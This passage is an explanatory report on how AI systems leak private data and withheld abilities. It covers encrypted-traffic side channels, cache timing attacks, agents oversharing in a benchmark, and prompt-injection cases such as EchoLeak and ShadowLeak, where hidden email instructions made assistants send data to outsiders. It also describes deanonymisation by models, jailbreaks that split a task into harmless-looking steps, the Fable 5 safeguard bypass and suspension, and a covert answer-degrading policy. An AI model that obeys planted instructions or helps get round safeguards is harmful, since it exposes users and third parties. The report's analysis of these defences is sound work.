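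An observer who knows C can subtract it and learn the length of the original piece. If each piece holds one token, the observer learns the length of every token in order, which rules out most possible sentences. Weiss and colleagues had already trained a language model to reconstruct plausible replies from these lengths. Some services now group several tokens in each piece, which makes reconstruction harder.

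In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer who can record encrypted traffic but not decrypt it could still recognise the topic of a conversation. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to tell the money laundering questions from the others using the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the gaps between them. They left 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data, so the classifiers had to recognise new wordings, but only of much the same question.

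McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the true-positive rate. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this experiment. The score was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. It was lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82–84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71–78%, possibly because their services group more tokens together.

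About half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results for traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report that an observer could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision.

A precision of 100% requires a false-positive rate of zero, and the experiment was too small to establish that. It included at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model. Even if a classifier had examined all of them and flagged none, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.026%, at 95% confidence.

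Suppose an observer monitors 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 about money laundering, and correctly flags 100 of the 1,000. At that false-positive rate, 0.026%, the observer would also wrongly flag about 2,600 unrelated conversations, so only about 4% of the flags would be correct. The actual rate may be far lower, but the experiment can't show whether it is. A government that used such a system to look for dissidents might accept many false flags anyway, despite the harm to the people it wrongly suspected.

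The experiment covered one topic and one question at a time. An observer would need to train a classifier for each topic and probably for each model, and long conversations that moved between subjects might be harder to classify. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than the two researchers did.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Several providers have introduced initial countermeasures after hearing from the researchers.

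A service could also send the reply only when it is complete. Users would wait longer for the first words, and the total length would still be visible. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues showed that the total length can also reveal information. In a translation service, for example, some languages need more tokens than others, so the time a reply takes can indicate which language the user asked for.

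### Replies that arrive faster because someone else asked

A shared cache can reveal what another customer wrote, even to someone who cannot observe that customer's connection. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Many services save the results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. Some services also reuse results for prompts with a similar meaning.

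If customers share the cache, one can submit a guess at another's text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests somebody recently sent the same text. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Zheng and colleagues, who used this method to infer other users' prompts when attacker and victim shared a server. Hou and colleagues cite a related attack, PromptPeek, which reconstructed prompts from the way a server used its cache.

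A reply can also be fast by coincidence, for example because the server is less busy. If 1% of replies to new text arrived as quickly as replies to cached text, an attacker who tried 1,000 guesses, only one of them right, would get about ten false matches along with the true one. Repeating a guess doesn't easily solve the problem, because the first attempt may put the text in the cache and make every later reply to that guess fast.

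The attacker also has to guess the beginning of the text closely. McDonald and Bar Or inserted random spaces into their questions to keep caching from affecting their measurements. A long personal letter is therefore a difficult target, while a standard form with one unknown name or diagnosis is much easier.

The most direct fix is to give each customer a separate cache. The service can then no longer reuse text across customers, but it can still reuse each customer's own text. An operator that serves many people through one account would have to separate those people itself, because the developer may see them all as one customer.

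### Assistants that share too much

An assistant connected to mail, calendars and files can disclose private information without any technical fault. In the simplest case, a company gives an assistant permission to search all its documents and lets every employee ask it questions. An employee who can't open the salary spreadsheet can then find out what a colleague earns by asking the assistant. To prevent this, the assistant has to search only the documents that the person asking is allowed to open. Even then, if someone has mistakenly shared the spreadsheet with the whole company, the assistant makes it much easier to find.

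Permissions can't prevent a leak when the user is entitled to see everything but the recipient of a message is not. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. The agents worked in an artificial workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios gave the agent an everyday request and a recipient, and nobody was trying to extract information. Following the idea of contextual integrity, each scenario also specified which items the agent's message had to include and which it had to leave out.

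The scenarios covered three kinds of mistake. In 75, the request was vague (for example, "summarise my list"), and the agent might send everything. In 24, some of the information was unsuitable for that recipient. In the other 18, private items were next to the ones the agent needed.

An agent that refuses every task never leaks, so the researchers also calculated the leak rate among the tasks an agent attempted:

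leak rate when attempting = overall leak rate ÷ (1 − refusal rate)

The table shows six of the 15 agents. The second column gives the share of scenarios in which the agent included everything required.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
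| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the task required and also leaked the most. Opus 4.7 did most of the tasks without leaking much, although it still leaked in a third of the scenarios where private items were next to relevant ones.

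Goel and Gurevych recommend using the test to compare agents. Its rates don't predict how often an assistant leaks in ordinary use, because the test is deliberately hard. Software generated the scenarios by repeatedly modifying everyday requests, trying them on other models and favouring versions in which those models completed the task and leaked.

In the main test, the agents read the workspace as structured text and wrote only the final message or calendar entry. In another test, two of the agents operated the applications on screen in 50 scenarios. Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of its 14 runs that produced a message or other output, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of its 10. Many of the other runs reached a 20-step limit before the agent produced anything, so these samples are too small for precise rates.

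Judgements about what counts as a leak can be debatable. In one Opus run, the user said that someone called Nora wanted a status update, and asked the agent to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining". Opus sent all 12 unfinished items. The researchers counted four of them as leaks, including reminders about a plumber and a vet. A careful human assistant would probably have left those out, but the agent did more or less what the user said. In a much clearer case, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

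Better instructions reduced leaks considerably. The researchers tested three versions on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One told the agent to read only what the task needed, another gave it a short list of privacy questions, and the third had it identify the recipient and what was appropriate to share with them before writing. The average leak rate among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also completed more tasks, so the drop wasn't simply due to refusals.

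Instructions did better here than they did at protecting system prompts, probably because nobody was trying to get round them.

A separate filter that removed private items from finished messages did worse overall. It reduced average leakage across all scenarios from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that included everything required fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it often deleted things the recipient needed.

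### Instructions hidden in messages and documents

An outsider can also make a connected assistant leak data by sending it text to read, because the assistant may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was an early example in a widely used product. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send information from those documents to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

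Researchers found similar weaknesses in ChatGPT. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) describes one that could expose files in a user's Google Drive through a planted document. Another, called ShadowLeak, allowed a single email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent disclose data from a Gmail inbox. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* notes that the data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's employer could not have detected the leak on its own network.

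OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak blocked only one way of sending data out, and the assistant could still treat an email as an instruction. The agent had sent data out by adding it to web addresses that it then opened, so OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it was given. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found a way to send data out without changing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that he told OpenAI in September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed the problem in mid-December.

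In September 2026 the security company Check Point described a less obvious way for data to leak between ChatGPT accounts, as ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports. ChatGPT runs code for each user in an isolated environment, but all these environments could reach the same internal service for software packages. Check Point found that one account could write notes there that another could read. In its test, a hidden task told the victim's ChatGPT to fetch data from Gmail and leave it in the shared service, where the attacker collected it. The victim's conversation continued as normal, apart from a small notice that ChatGPT had "Talked to Gmail". OpenAI has since retired the service.

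All these attacks needed the assistant to read an outsider's text, have access to private data and have some way of sending data out. An operator can prevent the leak by removing any one of these. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and usually needs the rest of the inbox to be useful, so its ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict. An operator could, for example, make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. The operator would still have to find every other route by which data could leave, including ones few people would have thought to check, such as a service for software packages.

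## Conclusions and abilities that users were not meant to obtain

When an assistant reveals an email or a salary, the information comes from a record that the operator could have locked or deleted. But a model can also infer information that isn't in any record. If someone mentions a road junction in one post and night shifts at a hospital in another, a model may work out where that person lives and works, although neither post gives an address or an employer.

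When a model identifies a private individual, its conclusion is a leak only if the developer has told it not to identify such people, but that person may suffer the same harm either way.

### How scattered remarks reveal a person

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a comment by someone who always gets stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly concluded that the writer was from Melbourne, where hook turns are especially common. A model's training data links many such phrases to places, ages and jobs, so a single phrase can make one answer much more probable than the others.

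Further clues narrow the possibilities quickly. Suppose a woman's comments place her in a city of five million people and also suggest her sex, her exact age and an occupation that one resident in 500 has. If one resident in 70 is her age and these facts are independent of one another, the number of people who fit is

5,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/70 × 1/500 ≈ 71

One more detail true of about one person in 70, such as an unusual hobby, would leave roughly one candidate. These numbers are invented, but real populations behave similarly. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

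A photograph contains clues of the same kind. The side of the road that cars drive on, the language of a shop sign, the plants and the shape of the roofs each rule out much of the world, and a model that accepts images can combine them. Phones often store a picture's coordinates in the file, but deleting them leaves the visible clues in place. Both studies used only text, so their success rates don't apply to photographs.

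### Guessing attributes from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues measured how accurate such inferences are using 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could tell about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, which took about 112 hours. They could see which Reddit communities the comments came from and could search the web in difficult cases, while the nine models they tested had only the comments.

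At best, the first guess was correct about 85% of the time, and one of the first three guesses was correct about 95% of the time. The models cost about 1/100 as much as the human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

Many of the inferences were easy. The researchers gave almost three-quarters of the 1,184 attributes one of the two lowest difficulty ratings, and the largest group, 311, concerned the person's sex, which a guess would often get right. The researchers also chose the correct answers by reading the profiles, so the 85% figure measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader, who may sometimes have been wrong. Even so, a stalker or fraudster could now use a model to study a hundred people this carefully with the resources once needed to study one.

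Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that its operator had secretly instructed to learn about its users. The chatbot asked harmless-looking questions and drew conclusions from the answers. The operator of such a chatbot obtains information that users didn't mean to give, and users have no way of knowing because they never see the system prompt containing the instruction.

### From attributes to names

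Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could go on to name the person. So that they could verify each identity, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and identifying links, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web.

The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest:

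recall = 226 ÷ 338 ≈ 67%

precision = 226 ÷ (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think a human investigator might need hours to do the same.

It was hard to tell how much of this success came from the model and how much from the search engine, so the researchers built a second method with fixed stages. First, a language model extracts clues from each account's posts. Software then converts the clues into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and finds the known profiles closest to the account. A model compares the leading candidates in detail and chooses one. Finally, the method gives each match a confidence score so that an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

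The baseline was a version of a well-known earlier method that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. This method needs structured data such as ratings, and it did very badly on accounts that consisted of ordinary writing.

| Test | Baseline recall | Recall with language models | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, agent with web search | not tested | 67% | 90% |
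| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, agent with web search | not tested | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| Hacker News accounts matched to LinkedIn, fixed stages | 0.1% | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched across film communities, fixed stages | 0% | 2.8% | 99% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing the candidates in detail. Without that comparison, the fixed method matched only 4.4% of the Hacker News accounts at 99% precision.

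These rates would probably be lower for people who want to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had published their real names, so they had little reason to avoid giving clues. Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. The researchers also left in details such as institutions and the names of people connected to the user. The result for film communities shows that the task can be much harder when the two sets of posts have less in common.

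The main tests of the fixed method also assumed that every account had a match among the known profiles. With 1,000 such accounts, a recall of 45.1% and a precision of 99% mean about 451 correct names and five wrong ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts had a match and the method still gave about five wrong names, it would correctly identify four or five people, and about half of the names it gave would be wrong. An attacker who relied on the 99% figure could easily harass the wrong person.

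The most realistic test of the agent used people who actually were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li had earlier identified six of 24 scientists by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps that didn't trigger the model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists without splitting the task. They believe it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. They checked the matches by hand against published work, so they can't be sure of the exact number.

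### Why deleting names does not prevent this

Anonymisation software is designed to find details that can identify someone on their own, such as names, phone numbers and account handles. A model can infer someone's identity from details that do so only in combination. In the example of the 71 residents, such software would not have flagged any single clue. Staab and colleagues ran comments through commercial anonymisation tools and found that models could still infer many attributes, including age and location, partly from regional slang.

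Removing every useful clue from a text would work, but it would also remove most of what the writer wanted to say. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured data, such as film ratings, the only generally effective protection has been not to release it. They suggest that people may have to think about ordinary writing the same way, though they acknowledge that online communities depend on people sharing it.

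Developers can train models to refuse to identify people. In 2023, most of the models that Staab and colleagues tested did not filter such requests, and by 2026 some did. But summarising someone's posts and finding the paper that matches a project description are ordinary requests, and Li's result shows that a user can combine them to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues kept their agent and its exact prompts private to make misuse harder.

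### Abilities that remain in the model

A developer can't easily remove the close reading and searching skills behind these inferences, because customers pay for them. Hacking skills are also hard to separate from ordinary programming skills. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. The Hacktron researchers nevertheless needed Opus 5 for their attack through OpenAI's forum.

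Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguard classifiers, but the ability stays in the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are an unusually clear example because they share weights, according to the company's safety report on the pair, the *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is available only to approved organisations, without some of those safeguards.

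In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known faults in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual protections absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, but a customer who asks it for an attack like this should get a reply from Opus 4.8 instead.

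A developer has to know what a model can do before deciding what to block, and tests may miss some of the model's abilities. If a model refuses a test question, the tester learns little about whether it could have answered. Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, with the training to refuse removed. Even this version considered refusing, or performed below its ability, on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

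Results also depend on the testers' effort and skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's hacking skills and said that letting it write more tokens would probably have improved its performance. In another cybersecurity test, telling Mythos 5 to keep going when it stopped early raised its average score from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. Among chemists who worked with it, those who already knew more got more useful results. A test therefore gives a lower limit on a model's ability, and a user with more skill or patience than the testers might find something that the developer did not know it needed to block.

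### Thresholds and the safety margin

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading some of the numbers the model computes internally, and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Both results together determine whether the safeguard blocks the exchange. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead in Anthropic's apps, and the user gets a notice. Software that uses the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has chosen to have another model answer.

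A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which requests are blocked. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raises these rates to 99% and 5%. The service then blocks 90 more harmful requests and about 45,000 more harmless ones. The classifier's advantage, which is the difference between the two rates, rises from 0.895 to 0.94, but the share of blocked requests that are harmful falls from about 15% to about 2%.

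Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistaken blocks, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin limits the damage from some jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly weakens the safeguard may reach only requests inside the margin. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful task, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

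At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's classifiers would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Sessions about biology and chemistry were affected far more often, because most of those requests went to Opus 4.8. One reason was Fable 5's skill with adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. It could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, which could speed up the development of treatments but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier that blocks this work to prevent misuse also blocks research on treatments, unless Anthropic can tell who is asking. The company planned to give approved biologists access without those safeguards.

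Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, so that it could look for jailbreaks spread over many requests. It logs each time staff look at this data, and says it deletes nearly all of it after 30 days. The policy helps keep users from obtaining the blocked abilities, but it also creates another store of private conversations that could leak.

The safeguards did well in most tests before launch. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks, and it succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8. A public competition received about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. However, the entrants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation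 after a block, as a real attacker might.

AISI got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

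### The suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that protect important software. It launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

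Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers got it to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to block. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

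On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with officials. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

The US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive, a kind of order that normally limits what companies may sell or send abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access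 to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave users nothing new. It says that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. By this account, the technique reached only into the safety margin and added almost no capability. Anthropic added that if governments withdrew models over a finding like this, almost no developer could release a new one.

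Government officials described something much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same national security risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level. Officials therefore had a reason to treat a jailbreak of Fable 5 differently from the same jailbreak of a weaker model, because it would expose greater abilities.

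Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that Amodei refused both. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Politico report in which a senior White House official said that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

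The government's third concern was Chinese access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that it was unclear how the White House had learned of any access and which organisation was involved. Nolan adds that the government reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations. This part of the government's case is hard to assess without more evidence.

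The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison concerned the output Amazon obtained, while the officials worried about what else the same technique might obtain. A weaker model can reproduce a simple result even if the technique would also unlock much harder ones in Fable 5. Applying the technique to tasks on which the models' scores differ widely, such as the Firefox test, would address this directly. If Fable 5 then succeeded about 88% of the time, the officials would be right that the bypass opened its full abilities. A score near Opus 4.8's 8.8% would support Anthropic.

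Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it gives no result from a test of this kind. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it named the models it had compared, so outsiders with access to the report could check the claim. Officials offered no comparable public evidence that the bypass gave access to everything, and Amazon declined to discuss the details. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this technique. AISI's partial success before launch still gave the government some reason to doubt the safeguards more generally.

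People outside the company also criticised the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The administration and Anthropic had already clashed earlier in the year, when the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after it refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the decision.

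### The new classifier and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described, and says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after 19 days.

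Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Center's opinion matters because it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the ban, but this is Anthropic's account of that opinion. The finding would also suggest that the original safeguards were strong before the suspension.

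The repair made the model less useful to some ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the model would no longer answer basic biology questions. If Anthropic was right that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work, the new classifier widened the safety margin without preventing much harm. The company may have thought this a reasonable compromise to get the model back. Anthropic's later model, Opus 5, passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

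The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no common method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### A restriction that users could not see

Two days before the export ban, Anthropic was in trouble over a different kind of concealment, which was not telling users when some of Fable 5's limits applied. For the limits on cybersecurity, biology and distillation, the user got a notice that another model was answering. Fable 5 originally had a fourth set of limits, on work that could help build other leading AI models, such as designing the systems used to train them, because Anthropic worried about speeding up competitors who might not have adequate safeguards. The original safety report, as quoted by Willison, said that these limits "will not be visible to the user".

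Fable 5 would still have answered these requests, but less well. According to the rest of the passage, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, changing the model's internal numbers while it was writing, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

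Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to being underhandedly denied access to the best models for his research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its top model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

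A hidden limit causes problems that an open refusal does not. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the task is too hard or the developer has weakened the model. A researcher might publish a comparison of models without knowing that one of them had been weakened. The classifier's mistakes would also be harder to correct, because people whose harmless work it had flagged would not know that they had anything to report.

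Secrecy had one practical advantage for Anthropic, because visible notices help people find a classifier's boundary. But the company had already accepted that risk for cybersecurity, where a successful jailbreak could do more immediate harm, so its case for secrecy here was weak.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the launch. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests that the classifier flags as work on leading AI models now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as the others do. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

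## Who is harmed, and who sometimes benefits

Critics got Fable 5's hidden limits reversed within a day because Anthropic had described them in a document that researchers read. Most people whose information leaks get no such warning. The effect on them depends largely on who receives the information and how they use it.

### From exposure to harm

A leak usually causes harm only if a recipient notices the material, understands it, can use it and acts on it. Many leaks don't meet all these conditions. As far as anyone knows, only the Cybernews researchers noticed 302.ai's open storage. Anyone could download the programming logs that contained encrypted reasoning, but readers who couldn't decode the reasoning couldn't understand it. The phone number that ChatGPT gave Novak was real, but he had given it up a few years earlier, so a caller would not have reached him. Most people who saw a stranger's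 chat title in March 2023 presumably had no reason to act on it.

The number of recipients is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Suppose 10,000 strangers can open a chat log that contains a woman's home address. If 5% of them notice the address, half of those can tell whose it is, and one in 10,000 of those would misuse it, the expected number of people who act is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.025

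If a chatbot gives the same address to an abusive former partner, the leak reaches only one person, but it could easily be more dangerous than a wider one because he already knows whose address it is and what he wants it for.

Recipients can also cause harm without meaning to. La Nación's *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* gives more detail on the Spanish engineer whose phone number Gemini and ChatGPT gave to customers of various businesses. Fernando, who withheld his surname, heard from a woman demanding a refund from an online pharmacy, a man looking for a used mountain bike and someone asking about an order of mangoes. Another woman, who apparently thought she was writing to a clinic, asked the price of an intimate medical treatment. Her message showed her name and photograph, so the mistake compromised her privacy as well as his.

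Google told the newspaper that the model had invented the number. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge and Valencia, also thinks so, because the chatbots gave it for several unrelated shops. Linda Petrini, who researches AI safety, suspects that the number appears on real business websites. Fernando received the messages whichever explanation is right, but if Google is right, they did not result from a leak.

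Exposure can harm someone even if nobody who receives the information acts on it. Fernando said the messages so far had done no damage, but he worried about who might get his number next, given the things people ask chatbots about. Someone who learns that strangers could have read their medical questions may stop asking such questions, or feel forced to tell their family about them before somebody else does.

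### Who loses what

| Group | Typical loss | Who could have prevented it | Would they find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subjects who never used the system | Privacy, safety, time spent on unwanted contact | The developer, the operator or whoever published the data | Rarely, unless a stranger contacts them |
| Users | Private conversations and account details | The operator, and sometimes the user | Often only if the operator tells them |
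| Operators | Passwords, valuable prompts, customers' trust | Usually the operator | Sometimes, from an unexpected bill or a researcher |
| Developers | Trade secrets, reputation, sales | The developer | Usually, once outsiders publish |
| Security staff | Time spent replacing keys and investigating | The programmers and managers who deployed the system | Often late, because standard alerts can miss it |
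| The wider public, when an ability leaks | Damage from attacks that the ability makes easier | The developer | They notice the attack but hardly ever its link to a leak |

People whose personal data is revealed are in the weakest position because they have no account to close or settings to change. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 and correct, current work addresses for four others. The people living at those home addresses face the same danger whether or not xAI, Grok's developer, meant the system to withhold the information.

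Grok credited some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. Stalkers have used brokers for decades to find people, some of whom they then assaulted or even murdered. Sherman, who writes for the privacy group EPIC, blames the brokers for selling the data and accepts that a violent person could also find these companies through a search engine, but he objects that chatbots make the search easier. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused when he asked for "someone's home address", but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because he gave no name and they had no address to provide. When he asked where else to look, Gemini named broker sites. ChatGPT at first described only the type of site, but named ten brokers when asked.

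Users can sometimes prevent their own losses. *AI Platforms Security*, Sidorkin's 2025 review of incidents at five large AI companies, describes how Samsung engineers put confidential source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT on three occasions in 2023. The material did not leave OpenAI's servers, but the possibility of a leak still led Samsung to ban such tools on company devices and begin developing its own assistant.

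Security staff have to deal with leaks that other people caused. According to SC Media's *Leaky chatbots*, the company Truffle Security found more than 12,000 live keys and other credentials in public datasets used to train language models. Someone has to replace each one but may not know it is public. SC Media also cites Cobalt, a security-testing company, which found in 2024 that companies had fixed only 21% of the AI-specific flaws it reported, compared with 76% of API flaws. Cobalt's technology chief blames companies for deploying AI faster than they can secure it. Another likely reason is that an operator that rents a model can't retrain it, whereas a programmer can correct a faulty permission check.

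When an ability leaks, the victims may have no connection to the AI system. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker will investigate its own network, but it is unlikely to find evidence there that the attacker wrote the malware with a jailbroken model. The model's developer might find that evidence in its logs, if it kept them and knew what to look for.

### What can be undone

A leaked key is the easiest loss to repair because the owner can cancel it, and every copy immediately stops working. But cancelling the key doesn't recover records that someone has already fetched with it, and the owner can't cancel it until they learn of the leak.

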